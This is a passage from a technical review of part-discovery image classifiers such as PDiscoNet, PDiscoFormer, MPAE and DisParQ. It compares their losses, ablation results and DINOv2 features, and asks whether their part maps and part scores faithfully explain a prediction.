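Here τₙ is the nth smallest of the N values for a part, F⁻¹((2n − 1)/2N) is the matching quantile of the prior, and ε is a small constant for numerical stability. Huang and Li added the logarithms because a prototype far from every patch would otherwise receive almost no gradient and never recover.

For iNaturalist, a collection with over 5,000 plant and animal species, the Beta distribution has parameters 0.002 and 0.001, so each part should be present in about two thirds of the images. In a batch of four images, the targets are practically 0, 1, 1 and 1. If a part's sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss pushes the 0.1 down and the other three up.

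For birds and faces, the parameters are 1 and 0.001, which give the distribution a single peak at 1 instead of a U shape. The prior therefore assumes that every part appears in practically every image. The face experiment tested this assumption, which suits faces but not birds with hidden legs.

The prior can't be right for every part on iNaturalist. If petals and fur each occurred in two thirds of the photographs, at least a third of the photographs would have to show both. Huang and Li suspect that using one distribution for every part caused many of their model's failures there. Training also requires moderate to large batches, because a few images give a poor estimate of how often a part occurs.

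### Part dropout

A bird's head is often enough to identify the species. Once a model has learned to use the head, the classification loss provides little signal for learning the other parts. Van der Klis and colleagues counter this with part dropout, which removes whole part vectors at random during training. When the head is missing, the model has to identify the species from the wings or the legs.

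They varied the rate on CUB with eight parts. Agreement is again the normalised mutual information.

| Share of parts dropped | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.3 | 86.9% |
| 30% | 49.2 | 87.3% |
| 50% | 50.1 | 86.7% |
| 70% | 49.6 | 86.3% |
| 90% | 54.4 | 83.3% |

Raising the part dropout rate from 30% to 90% improves the parts by about five points but lowers accuracy by four. At 90%, fewer than one of the eight parts is kept on average, so the model has to be able to identify the bird from any single part. Van der Klis and colleagues think this keeps spurious parts from forming but also stops the model from learning how parts complement each other, for example when two species share a head pattern but differ in the wing.

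Most legs aren't enough to identify a species, though the extreme setting implies that every part is. The model could identify the species from a leg vector more easily if the vector also carried information about the plumage, which a deep backbone can supply. A high dropout rate may therefore produce better-placed parts with less local features. The agreement score can't measure how local the features are, since it depends only on where the maps lie.

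### What the assumptions cost in accuracy

Van der Klis and colleagues also removed PDiscoNet's components one at a time, using 16 parts on CUB and 8 on PartImageNet.

| Version | CUB agreement | CUB accuracy | PartImageNet agreement | PartImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 56.9 | 87.5% | 27.1 | 88.6% |
| No orthogonality loss | 36.1 | 86.2% | 16.3 | 89.1% |
| No equivariance loss | 40.2 | 86.6% | 17.6 | 89.9% |
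| No presence loss | 55.2 | 87.2% | 12.2 | 88.5% |
| No concentration loss | 52.4 | 86.8% | 19.7 | 90.3% |
| No part dropout | 46.4 | 86.9% | 20.0 | 89.7% |

Accuracies on CUB differ by at most 1.3 points, while agreement varies by more than 20. Huang and Li's face experiment showed the same pattern but tested fewer assumptions. On birds, orthogonality and equivariance matter most, and the presence loss hardly matters, probably because most bird photographs show most of the parts. On PartImageNet, where a part may belong to only a few kinds of object, the presence loss matters most.

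On PartImageNet, removing any component except the presence loss raises accuracy, as removing modulation did, so better parts seem to come with lower accuracy on this dataset. With 1,664 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so most of the rises could be chance. All the comparisons also use the same full model, which may have had an unlucky training run.

On PartImageNet, PDiscoNet's best accuracy was 89.0%, with 25 parts, while an ordinary ResNet-101 classifier that van der Klis and colleagues trained in the same setting reached 90.8%. Some of this gap may be avoidable, because they chose the loss weights on bird photographs and used the same weights for every dataset.

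On CUB, PDiscoNet beat the plain network, 87.5% to 85.4%, but this does not show that parts make bird classifiers more accurate. Huang and Li's own ResNet-101 reached 87.7% on the same dataset, slightly more than either part-based model. The training recipe can evidently make a difference of two points, as large as the supposed gain. A safer reading is that using parts reduces accuracy on birds little, if at all.

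If the assumptions largely determine which parts a model finds, a model trained without class labels should also find good parts. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for both kinds of model. On CUB with 16 parts, the label-free MPAE has an agreement score of 79.0, compared with 56.9 for the original PDiscoNet and 68.6 for a version with a vision transformer backbone. On CelebA, PDiscoNet scores higher, with 77.4 compared with 70.2 for MPAE.

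The labels probably help on faces because they train the model to pick out details within the face. Van der Klis and colleagues show that merely clustering the features of a pretrained transformer tends to put the entire face into one part and use the other parts for hair and clothing. This is a reasonable way to divide a portrait, but it is no use for telling two people apart.

### How many parts

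None of these losses determines K, the number of parts. Choudhury and colleagues leave it to the user because no level of detail is the correct one. For example, a person's arm could be one part, or the hand and fingers could be separate parts.

A model with too few parts groups together things that people distinguish. Aniraj and colleagues found that PDiscoFormer with four parts assigns a bird's beak and legs to the same part, as Huang and Li's five-part model also did. With 16 parts, it separates different regions of the wing. Flowers need fewer parts. With two, the model divides a flower into the calyx, the green cup at its base, and the corolla, the ring of petals. With four or eight, it tends to cut these into pieces with no obvious meaning.

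Adding parts doesn't always divide the object more finely. *SCOPS* reports that with many parts or few images, the model starts to treat common pieces of background as parts, and it uses a separate salient-object detector to prevent this. Extra parts can also be redundant. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that their part detectors overlapped more as the number of detectors grew. On PartImageNet, PDiscoFormer mostly uses the extra parts for other kinds of object, so the number it uses for any one kind stays almost constant as the total grows from 8 to 50.

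Accuracy is only a rough guide to choosing K, the number of parts. A classifier built on the detectors of Xu-Darme and colleagues identified 70.1% of the birds correctly with two parts, 79.2% with four, 81.5% with six and 82.3% with eight, but did no better with ten. This suggests a minimum of about eight parts for birds, but it doesn't show whether 16 would make a better explanation. On PartImageNet, accuracy and agreement with the annotated parts conflict. When van der Klis and colleagues went from 25 parts to 50, PDiscoNet's agreement rose from 32.4 to 41.5 and its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 86.1%.

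Aniraj and colleagues describe choosing K automatically as an open problem. DisParQ partly avoids it by using a large bank of concepts. For each image, Pardyl and colleagues average every concept's map over the grid and keep the 16 concepts with the highest averages, so a snake and an aeroplane need not share any. During training they also balance the averages across each batch so that a few concepts don't dominate, which is much the same purpose as a presence loss. Someone still has to choose how many concepts to keep, and ranking them by their average favours large regions, so a patch of sky may be kept instead of a bird's eye.

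## What pretrained vision transformers contribute to the parts

The model assigns the heads of two different birds to the same part if the backbone gives them similar features. The backbone may have learned these features during pretraining, or later from the species labels used to train the classifier.

### What the features contain before any training on parts

Most recent models of this kind start from DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. It learned to produce matching outputs for differently cropped and altered copies of the same image. This training doesn't specify any parts, but patches on a bird's eye still get features similar to those of other eyes, and wing patches get features similar to those of other wings.

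Rawlekar and colleagues tested how well these features identify object parts without any further training. Their method, Part-DINO, takes a mask of the object from a separate tool and cuts the object into small regions along lines of strong contrast. It averages the DINOv2 features within each region, then clusters the regions from a set of reference images by these averages. The K cluster centres serve as part prototypes, and the method assigns each region of a new image to the nearest one.

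On CUB with 16 parts, the result agrees with the annotated body parts almost as well as PDiscoNet trained with species labels on the same backbone (65.5 against 68.6). An even simpler method, clustering single patches inside an object mask, scores 56.9, the same as the original convolutional PDiscoNet. For birds, then, most of the agreement is available before training starts, provided that another method locates the bird.

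On PartImageNet, Part-DINO uses a separate set of prototypes for each category, so its reference images have to be sorted by category first. Sorting them takes the same information as image-level labels. On faces with 16 parts, Part-DINO scores 41.0, compared with 77.4 for PDiscoNet and about 2 for clustering single patches.

The features are also more useful for recognising a part than for finding its edge. Rawlekar and colleagues examined 26,459 patches on objects and found that 22% contained pixels from more than one part. The closer a patch lay to a boundary, the less clearly its features belonged to one part. The researchers therefore take the outlines from contrast in the image.

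### How PDiscoFormer uses the features

In PDiscoFormer, Aniraj and colleagues train DINOv2 with class labels but freeze the backbone except for some of its inputs: the position embeddings (which encode where each patch lies), the class token (whose output summarises the whole image) and the register tokens (extra inputs that the network uses as working space). These inputs have a learning rate a thousand times lower than the layer that forms the prototypes. Self-attention mixes them into every patch, so even small adjustments can shift all the features. Training takes four hours for CUB on four graphics cards and 14 minutes for Oxford Flowers.

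The assignment of patches to parts is PDiscoNet's softmax with random noise in the exponents:

aₖᵢ = exp(−‖zᵢ − pₖ‖² + γₖ) / Σₗ exp(−‖zᵢ − pₗ‖² + γₗ)

Each γ is a fresh draw from the Gumbel distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 1.3. The probability that a part gets the highest value at a patch equals its ordinary softmax value. A patch with values of 0.867 for part 1 and 0.117 for the background goes mainly to part 1 in about 87% of draws and mainly to the background in about 12%. A patch halfway between two prototypes switches between them from draw to draw, which makes it an unreliable input to the classifier, so training favors moving it closer to one of them. The released code also adds the noise at test time, so the same photograph can give different maps on different runs. Pardyl and colleagues switched the noise off for their comparisons.

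An entropy loss works towards the same end:

L_ent = −(1/(K+1)) Σₖ Σᵢ aₖᵢ log aₖᵢ

A patch contributes nothing if it belongs wholly to one part, and it contributes most if all parts share it equally.

The total variation loss takes the place of the concentration loss:

L_tv = (1/HW) Σₖ Σᵢ |∇aₖᵢ|

Here ∇aₖᵢ is the change in the map of part k between patch i and its neighbours. If every value is 0 or 1, the sum measures the length of the boundaries. For example, suppose an image has two blooms of 5 by 5 patches each, and each change between neighbouring patches counts as 1, leaving out the division by HW. Each bloom has a boundary of 20, and the background map has the same outline, so the total is 80. This holds whether the blooms share one part or each get their own, and however far apart they are. Because the petals of both blooms have similar features, one prototype can therefore cover both.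 The concentration loss would have heavily penalised assigning both blooms to one part.

For a snake lying in a single row of 25 patches, Aniraj and colleagues' loss is 104 if the snake is one part and 112 if it is cut into five, because every cut adds boundary. The concentration loss, by contrast, decreased with such cuts. Aniraj and colleagues describe their method as making no assumption about shape, which is slightly too strong, because a long thin part still has a higher loss than a compact one of the same area. For a square of 25 patches, the loss is only 40.

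A map without any boundaries has no variation at all, so the model could reduce this loss to zero by assigning the whole image to one part. The presence loss from PDiscoNet works against that, and so does PDiscoFormer's stricter loss for the background:

L_bg = −(1/B) Σ_b log maxᵢ (mᵢ āᵢ)

The sum runs over the B images in a batch, and āᵢ is the slightly smoothed background value at patch i. The weight mᵢ is 2(x − ½)² + 2(y − ½)², where x and y give the patch's position on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals 1 in the corners, 0.5 in the middle of an edge and 0 at the centre. A single clear corner of background brings the loss close to zero. If a flower fills all four corners and leaves only the middle of one edge free, the loss is about 0.69.

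The equivariance loss, the orthogonality loss and part dropout come from PDiscoNet. Aniraj and colleagues removed the components one at a time, using 16 parts on CUB and 25 on PartImageNet.

| Version | CUB agreement | CUB accuracy | PartImageNet agreement | PartImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.4 | 88.7% | 44.7 | 90.8% |
| No background loss | 68.7 | 83.6% | 41.1 | 89.8% |
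| No entropy loss | 66.9 | 88.2% | 39.2 | 91.2% |
| No equivariance loss | 56.9 | 83.7% | 43.4 | 90.5% |
| No orthogonality loss | 70.6 | 88.6% | 42.4 | 91.0% |
| No presence loss | 61.0 | 89.0% | 34.0 | 91.1% |
| No total variation loss | 70.8 | 80.2% | 33.7 | 90.5% |
| No normalisation per part | 70.7 | 69.7% | 31.1 | 89.7% |
| No part dropout | 70.3 | 87.1% | 33.1 | 90.0% |
| Ordinary softmax, no noise | 68.9 | 86.4% | 33.0 | 90.7% |

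The orthogonality loss is almost unnecessary in PDiscoFormer. Removing it lowers agreement on birds by three points, compared with more than 20 in the convolutional PDiscoNet, probably because DINOv2 already gives a head and a wing different features. Removing the equivariance loss still lowers agreement on birds by 16 points.

Removing the per-part normalisation hurts accuracy on birds far more than it hurts the parts. On PartImageNet, it lowers accuracy by only one point but agreement by almost 14, more than removing any other component does. Removing the total variation loss produces a similar split. Aniraj and colleagues report that without this loss the part maps activate at scattered places in the background, which may explain why bird accuracy suffers more than agreement with points on the bird's body.

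### The same losses on a different backbone

An appendix to the PDiscoFormer paper pairs each set of losses with each kind of backbone. The CUB results below use 16 parts, and the Oxford Flowers results use eight. Overlap measures how closely the combined parts match the true foreground.

| Losses | Backbone | CUB agreement | CUB accuracy | Flowers accuracy | Flowers overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
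| PDiscoNet | ResNet-101 | 56.9 | 87.5% | 81.0% | 49% |
| PDiscoFormer | ResNet-101 | 35.6 | 83.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| PDiscoNet | DINOv2 | 68.6 | 84.0% | 97.4% | 13% |
| PDiscoFormer | DINOv2, fully frozen | 69.5 | 85.1% | 99.5% | 72% |
| PDiscoFormer | DINOv2, inputs adjusted | 73.4 | 88.7% | 99.6% | 70% |

PDiscoFormer's looser losses improve agreement on birds by about five points with a DINOv2 backbone but reduce it by 21 points with a ResNet-101 backbone. On flowers, training with ResNet-101 collapses for every number of parts that Aniraj and colleagues tried. They conclude that a convolutional backbone pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, needs a strong assumption about shape to get consistent parts, and that DINOv2's features make it possible to drop the assumption. The experiment supports this for these two backbones, but it can't show which difference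 between them is responsible, because they differ in architecture, training data and whether they learned from labels.

High accuracy on flowers is weak evidence that a model has found good parts. PDiscoNet with DINOv2 classifies 97.4% of flower images correctly, although its parts hardly overlap with the flowers. DINOv2 can also classify accurately without parts. Pardyl and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to its summary of the whole image and reached 99.7% on Oxford Flowers and 90.4% on the bird dataset CUB, compared with 99.6% and 86.8% for PDiscoFormer in the same tests. PDiscoFormer is more accurate than PDiscoNet, but probably because it has a better backbone, and classifying through parts still lowers accuracy on birds by a few points.

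The fully frozen version helps separate the effect of the labels from that of pretraining. The features of every patch are fixed, so only the prototypes can change the maps. These prototypes are 17 lists of 768 numbers, one for each of the 16 parts and one for the background. Training on species labels can therefore move the boundaries between parts but can't change the underlying features. Agreement on birds is still 69.5, only four points lower than when the inputs can adjust.

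The frozen version, though, sometimes assigns sky to a foreground part. On PartImageNet with eight parts, it also uses the same part for the whole face of a bear or an alligator but only the snout of a dog or leopard. Adjusting the inputs makes the parts more consistent and improves accuracy, especially when there are many parts. On CUB, accuracy rises by 3.6 points with 16 parts and 0.2 points with four. Some of these gains may come from the equivariance loss and the other part losses rather than the class labels, since they all train the same inputs.

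### Learning parts by restoring hidden patches

If DINOv2 already provides most of the information needed to find parts, a model might not need class labels. MPAE, the model in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, learns parts by restoring masked images instead of classifying them.

The model hides 90% of an image's patches and passes the remaining 10% through a small encoder. A second network looks at the whole image and produces K + 1 part descriptors, one vector for each part and one for the background. Unlike PDiscoNet's prototypes, these vectors differ from image to image, so the head descriptor for a blackbird can contain yellow and the one for a crow can contain black. Meanwhile, a frozen DINOv2 with one small trainable layer on top gives every patch a feature vector Fᵢ. The model compares the patches with the descriptors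 Dₖ:

Pₖᵢ = exp(Dₖ · Fᵢ) / Σₗ exp(Dₗ · Fᵢ)

It then fills each hidden patch with the mixture Σₖ Pₖᵢ Dₖ, and a decoder predicts the original picture from the filled and visible patches.

With eight parts, the decoder has only nine descriptors to represent the hidden nine tenths of the picture. It does best when the patches that share a descriptor look alike, so a descriptor that covers half a wing and half the sky helps it little. The visible patches supply fine texture and outlines, which move the edges of the maps towards the real edges of the parts. Hiding more than 90% of the picture made the parts worse because too few visible patches remained to supply this detail.

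The restoration loss adds two differences between the original image I and the restored image I′:

L_r = ½ ‖I − I′‖₁ + ½ ‖Φ(I) − Φ(I′)‖₁

Φ stands for the features of VGG-19, an older convolutional network. On the larger version of PartImageNet with 50 parts, agreement fell from 55.1 to 22.3 when the restoration loss was removed, and to 19.7 when only the VGG-19 term was removed. The commonly used pretrained VGG-19 learned from ImageNet's class labels, so the method probably uses some label information indirectly, even though it is described as using no labels.

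Restoration also doesn't replace the assumptions about shape. Without the total variation loss, which MPAE shares with PDiscoFormer, agreement was 14.4.

The MPAE paper tests the effect of pretraining better than the comparison with ResNet-101 does, because it tries several vision transformers in the same role. Agreement was 55.1 using DINOv2, 33.2 using CLIP, which learned to match images to captions, and 17.2 using the encoder of Segment Anything, which learned to outline objects from human-guided masks. CLIP and DINOv2 are level on a different measure, the adjusted Rand index, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. Segment Anything does worst on both measures, so evidently neither being a transformer nor learning from a great deal of human annotation is enough to score well.

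On birds, MPAE's parts match the annotations better than PDiscoFormer's. But MPAE doesn't classify images, so its results don't show whether parts learned this way contain the information a classifier needs.

### Parts and their appearance in DisParQ

DisParQ addresses that gap. Pardyl and colleagues keep DINOv2 frozen and train the rest of the model to describe an image well enough that a decoder can recover DINOv2's output from the description. For each image, the model chooses up to 16 of its 1,024 concepts, assigns each location in a 32 by 32 grid to one of them, and records how each chosen concept looks in that image.

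The model computes this record, the appearance code, from the difference between the region's average features and the concept's prototype. It converts the difference into 768 numbers, splits them into 16 groups of 48, and replaces each group with the nearest of 64 stored entries. Each choice among 64 entries takes 6 bits, so the 16 groups take 96 bits. Each concept has its own stored entries, so the entries for a wheel only have to cover the ways wheels look.

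The whole description of a photograph is small:

| Content | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which 16 concepts occur | 16 × 10 | 160 |
| Which concept each location belongs to | 1,024 × 4 | 4,096 |
| How each concept looks | 16 × 96 | 1,536 |
| Total | | 5,792 |

At each location, the decoder adds a vector for the concept, one for its appearance and one for the position. A three-layer transformer combines the locations and predicts c, the single vector DINOv2 uses to summarise the image. The main loss is 1 − cos(ĉ, c), where ĉ is the prediction. The decoder doesn't have to rebuild the features of individual patches. Training has two stages. In the first, the appearance vectors can take any value while the concepts form. In the second, Pardyl and colleagues freeze the prototypes and introduce the codes.

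Class labels are used only afterwards, to fit a linear classifier to the decoder's output. On ImageNet this classifier reaches 83.2% accuracy, against 83.4% for the same kind of classifier on the backbone's own summary. On CUB the figures are 89.4% and 90.4%, and on a dataset of car models they are 91.0% and 93.2%. So a 724-byte description, learned without class labels, keeps nearly all the information a linear classifier could use.

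Much of this depends on the appearance codes. On PartImageNet, accuracy was 89.0% with them and 12.2 points lower when the decoder received only the concepts present and their locations. A much coarser code, with 64 possible appearances per concept (6 bits instead of 96), lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points from the full version.

The identity of the parts therefore gives only some of the evidence for a class. A snout, two ears and four legs indicate a four-legged animal, but many of the classes in PartImageNet are animals with those same parts. The problem should be greater for the yellow-headed blackbird, since all 200 species in CUB have a head and this one is distinguished by the colour of its head. Pardyl and colleagues didn't run this test on birds, and with 1,024 concepts for birds alone, some concepts could be specific enough to mean "yellow head". A partition model with only eight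 or 16 shared parts can't be that specific, so it has to encode the colour in its part vectors, which the coloured map doesn't show.

The 12.2 points may not come only from knowing what the parts look like, because the codes may contain other information. Pardyl and colleagues found that the codes for one concept tend to group by the class of the image they come from. They also acknowledge that the backbone's features can include context from outside a region.

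The designer's choices still matter here too, despite pretraining. DisParQ has a loss that encourages neighbouring locations with similar features to share a concept. Removing it lowered accuracy on PartImageNet by 0.1 points and the overlap between concepts and annotated parts by 6.9 points. Allowing four concepts per image instead of 16 raised accuracy by half a point but lowered the overlap by 15.3 points. The decoder, like a classifier, can work with many different divisions of an image.

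### Whether the parts need class labels

The best argument for labels is that they select the parts that matter for the task, since DINOv2's features distinguish far more things than a classifier needs. When MPAE was trained on faces and every part was required to appear at least once in each group of 32 photographs, it learned sunglasses and hands as parts and divided the face less finely. Sunglasses and hands are sensible parts to find in a portrait, but they're poor evidence of who the person is. Training the model to identify people would have encouraged it to use eyes and mouths instead.

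MPAE solved this problem without labels by reducing each group to eight photographs. Suppose 5% of portraits show sunglasses. A group of 32 then has an 81% chance of including at least one pair, but a group of eight has only a 34% chance, so a part for sunglasses would violate the requirement most of the time. The rule works because facial features are much more common than accessories. It would fail for a rare feature that matters for the task, such as a crest that only a few species of bird have. MPAE uses groups of eight for birds and faces but 64 for PartImageNet, where small groups restricted it to regions that many categories share.

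DisParQ has no comparable way to exclude image regions. Its 16 concepts have to cover the whole image, including the background, because DINOv2's summary does.

Training on class labels can also make the learned parts worse. Pardyl and colleagues tested this with ProtoQuant, a part-prototype network that normally begins by fine-tuning its entire backbone on class labels. They ran its next stage, which learns the prototypes without labels, on a frozen DINOv2 and on a fine-tuned one. On PartImageNet, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 85.2% to 89.1%, but the overlap with annotated parts fell from 33.7% to 9.3%. On CUB, the fine-tuned features separated species better but had lost most of what distinguished a wing from a tail. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 89.1%, while the error in locating body points from the prototype maps grew from 11.6 to 14.5, compared with 15.5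 for guessing each point's average position without looking at the image.

Training on labels may not be the only reason the parts get worse. PIP-Net, another part-prototype network, has a first stage that fine-tunes the backbone without labels, and its parts also got worse, as did its accuracy. Extensive fine-tuning seems able to damage DINOv2's parts whatever the objective. PDiscoFormer also trains on labels, but it changes very little of the backbone and uses several losses that protect the parts, and its agreement goes up.

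For birds, the evidence suggests that the parts come mainly from pretraining. For faces, the labels seem to contribute a good deal, since PDiscoNet with 16 parts does better on faces than the label-free methods, even with its older convolutional backbone. The most direct test would be to train PDiscoFormer with all its part losses and no classification loss. Aniraj and colleagues removed nearly every other component in their ablations but kept the classification loss.

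## The argument that parts explain a prediction

A part map can be stable and well placed without explaining the prediction. A separate program could colour the same regions after the classifier had finished, and the picture would look just as convincing. The designers of partition models believe that their maps do more than this, and their reasons add up to an argument with four premises:

1. The model computes the class score from the part vectors alone.
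2. Each part vector describes only the region that its map marks.
3. A part index means the same thing in every image.
4. People can recognise the part and use it.

Therefore, the part maps and part scores show a person what evidence the model used.

Van der Klis and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument. PDiscoNet's class scores are "independently extracted from each of the discovered parts" before the model combines them. Van der Klis and colleagues say that part maps, more than post-hoc methods, assure users that the prediction rests only on the regions shown, but they also make a concession about masks over deep features that undermines much of this claim. They want regions that are "semantically consistent across images", and they expect that after looking at a few images "we can easily assign semantic meaning to each part".

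Huang and Li base their interpretation on the part segmentation "and the contribution of each part for classification". To show each pixel's importance, they give each patch the attention weights of the parts it belongs to. This makes sense only if a region's features come from that region (locality), which they don't discuss. In the PDiscoFormer paper, Aniraj and colleagues describe parts as "semantically interpretable image regions" and say that those on four-legged animals "can immediately be interpreted", one as the snout and another as the ears. This is their own judgement from looking at the pictures.

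The conclusion needs all four premises. If the head vector also encodes leg colour, the sum over parts is still correct, but some of the evidence counted under the head comes from the legs. If part 3 is the head on blackbirds and the tail on gulls, a user who has learned to read it as "head" will misread the explanation for every gull.

### Why build the explanation into the model

Rudin wants explanations built into the model because a separate explanation can match the predictions and still be wrong about how the model made them. Her example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. Anyone who took that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race.

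Rudin observes that experts explain difficult image classifications to each other by pointing to parts of the picture and saying why those parts mattered. She wants networks to decide by reasoning about parts too, "so that the explanations are real, and not posthoc". Her example is ProtoPNet, which she helped develop. It computes the class from the similarity scores it shows the user. PDiscoNet likewise uses its part scores to compute the class.

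Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, though many researchers expect them to be. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data helped much more. She also suspects that many different models fit a typical dataset about equally well, and that a large enough set of such models will probably include an interpretable one.

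Partition models fit this picture, since changing the losses often changes the parts a lot and the accuracy only a little. But this also means two equally accurate models could recognise the same blackbird from different parts, one mainly from the head and the other mainly from the wings. Each explanation could be faithful to its own model. Rudin separates explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. A part score can only help explain how the model works, so it isn't evidence about which part an ornithologist should look at.

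Her argument is also weaker for the steps before the part vectors. ProtoPNet compares feature vectors in a way anyone can follow, but a deep network produces those vectors, as in every partition model. Making the last steps readable guarantees the first premise but does not settle the other three.

### Reading the part scores

The first premise holds by construction. PDiscoFormer even discards the transformer's class and register tokens, which can carry information about the whole image, before it pools the patches. The classifier receives only the part vectors. In PDiscoNet, the score for class c is therefore a sum with one term for each part:

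s(c) = Σₖ rₖ(c), where rₖ(c) = (1/K) w(c) · (mₖ ⊙ vₖ)

Here w(c) is the row of the classifier W for class c, and rₖ(c) is the contribution of part k to that class. Suppose a model with three parts sees a yellow-headed blackbird whose white wing patches are hidden, and produces these contributions:

| Part | Yellow-headed blackbird | Brewer's blackbird | Red-winged blackbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
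| Wings | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Body | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.9 |

If these are the only classes, the model predicts the yellow-headed blackbird with a probability of about 90%. Which parts explain that prediction depends on which other species it is compared with. The wings contribute the most to the yellow-headed blackbird's score, but they contribute slightly more to the score for Brewer's blackbird. The yellow-headed blackbird scores 2.2 points higher than Brewer's, and the head contributes +2.5 to that difference, the wings −0.2 and the body −0.1. In the comparison with the red-winged blackbird, the head contributes +2.6 and the wings +2.5.

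The raw contributions are also partly arbitrary. If you add 10 to the wings' contribution for every species, all the totals rise by 10 and the probabilities stay the same, but the wings seem to dominate. Adding the same list of numbers to every row of W shifts the contributions in this way. The differences between species are the numbers to read because the shift doesn't change them.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports differences of this kind for IsoPartFormer, a classifier that encodes each part separately. Its raw part scores measure how far a part falls short of a perfect match with a class, so they are never above zero, even for a part that strongly supports the prediction. The reported difference is the part's score for the predicted class minus its average score for the next three classes. Averaging over the two rivals in the table would give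 the head +2.55, the wings +1.15 and the body −0.05. These numbers add up correctly, but they hide that the wings favoured Brewer's blackbird. Comparing the prediction with one rival at a time avoids this.

PDiscoFormer's scores need more careful interpretation because its layer normalisation uses a mean and standard deviation taken over all the parts. Suppose the head vector is (3, 1) and the tail vector is (1, −1). The mean of the four numbers is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.41, so the head becomes (1.41, 0). If the tail changes to (−1, −3), the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the head becomes (1.34, 0.45). For a class that depends only on the second feature, the head's contribution was zero and is now nonzero, although only the tail changed. The parts' contributions still add up exactly to the class score, but each one depends on the other parts. Normalisation also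 gives hidden parts a nonzero vector, so the table for a bird with hidden legs could include points from the legs.

An exact sum is easy to get. If an ordinary network averages its patch features and applies a linear classifier, the contributions of the four quarters of a photograph add up exactly to the class score, even though the quarters are not object parts. Tomczyk and colleagues also note that the sum would be exact for any linear head. The first premise is therefore necessary for the argument but does little to support the conclusion by itself.

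### Attention weights and contributions

Huang and Li's model also gives each part an attention weight, and they take a large weight as a sign of "a more important region for classification". But the contribution of a part is its weight multiplied by its evidence for the class:

rₖ(c) = αₖ w(c) · f(zₖ)

Suppose the wings have a weight of 0.7 and evidence of −1 for the yellow-headed blackbird, while the head has a weight of 0.3 and evidence of +4. Multiplying weight by evidence gives contributions of −0.7 from the wings and +1.2 from the head, for a total of +0.5. An attention map would show the wings brighter than the head, even though the wings counted against the species.

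Attention weights can't show that a part counted against a prediction, because a softmax makes them all positive. Huang and Li's bird model computes one set of weights for each photograph and uses it for all 200 species, so a photograph's attention map for "Yellow-headed Blackbird" is identical to its map for any gull. This is the most extreme form of the problem Rudin illustrated with the husky and the flute. The face model has a separate set of weights for each attribute, so its map for "smiling" can differ from its map for "black hair".

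Huang and Li report that, on their sample birds, the model selects the beak with legs and the wings with tail as important regions, but not the head. The head could still have contributed a lot, since a small weight can multiply a large amount of evidence. Huang and Li also tested the attention maps on iNaturalist by checking whether the brightest point fell inside a box around the object. It fell outside in 7.6% of cases, compared with 11.8% for the saliency method Grad-CAM. This test only measures whether the model attends to the object, so a map could pass every time and still highlight parts that counted against the prediction.

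A part's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing that part. In the example, the attention weights have to sum to 1, so if you removed the wings and recalculated the weights, the head would get a weight of 1 and the score would rise from 0.5 to 4. Subtracting the wings' contribution of −0.7 from the original score would give only 1.2. PDiscoNet's weights are fixed at 1/K, so deleting a part vector changes the score by exactly that part's contribution. Deleting the part from the photograph may change the score by a different amount, because the backbone then computes new features for the rest of the bird.

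In Aniraj and colleagues' later design for predicting attributes, a softmax over the parts' scores sets the weights, so the part with the strongest evidence for the attribute always gets the largest weight. For example, scores of −1 and +4 give weights of 0.007 and 0.993. The weights are still misleading when every part's score is negative, meaning that every part is evidence against the attribute. Scores of −1 and −3 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the contributions (weight times score) are −0.88 and −0.36. The part with the weaker evidence against the attribute then appears to count more against it.

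### Where the model looked and what it found there

As van der Klis and colleagues suggest, a "head" map that lands on the feet is a reason to distrust the prediction. This warning works only if the third and fourth premises hold, meaning that part 3 marks the head in most photographs and the user has learned this. Otherwise, the user has no reason to find a map on the feet unusual.

They don't report how often misplaced maps come with wrong answers. When the head map lands on the feet, the prediction may well be right, since the features there can contain information about the rest of the bird. Using misplaced maps as a warning could also miss most errors. PDiscoNet with 16 parts misclassifies about 12.5% of the test birds. If the head map were misplaced in 4% of the photographs, and the model got every one of those wrong, the warning would catch fewer than a third of the errors.

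In the remaining errors, the part maps are in the right place but the predicted species is wrong. Van der Klis and colleagues found saliency maps uninformative in this case, and part maps alone have the same weakness, though they mark smaller regions. Part scores help more. Suppose the model mistakes a yellow-headed blackbird for Brewer's blackbird, and the head favours the correct species by 0.6 while the wings favour the wrong one by 0.9. The scores show that the wings outweighed the head, but not why. Shade may have dulled the yellow, or the wings may have counted for more because they filled more of the picture. The qualitative results in the PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer papers show part maps without scores, so readers can't tell from them which parts outweighed the others.

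The hardest case is a pair of species that differ only in the colour of one part, such as two blackbirds, one with a yellow head and the other with a brown one. A perfect partition model would mark the head on both birds, and the head's score would account for the whole difference between the species. But neither the map nor the score would show whether the model used the head's colour, the texture of its feathers or its contrast with the body.

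So even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. The maps and scores show where the evidence came from and how much it counted, but not what the evidence was. The experts in Rudin's description point to a part and explain why it matters, while a partition model only gives the part's location and a score.

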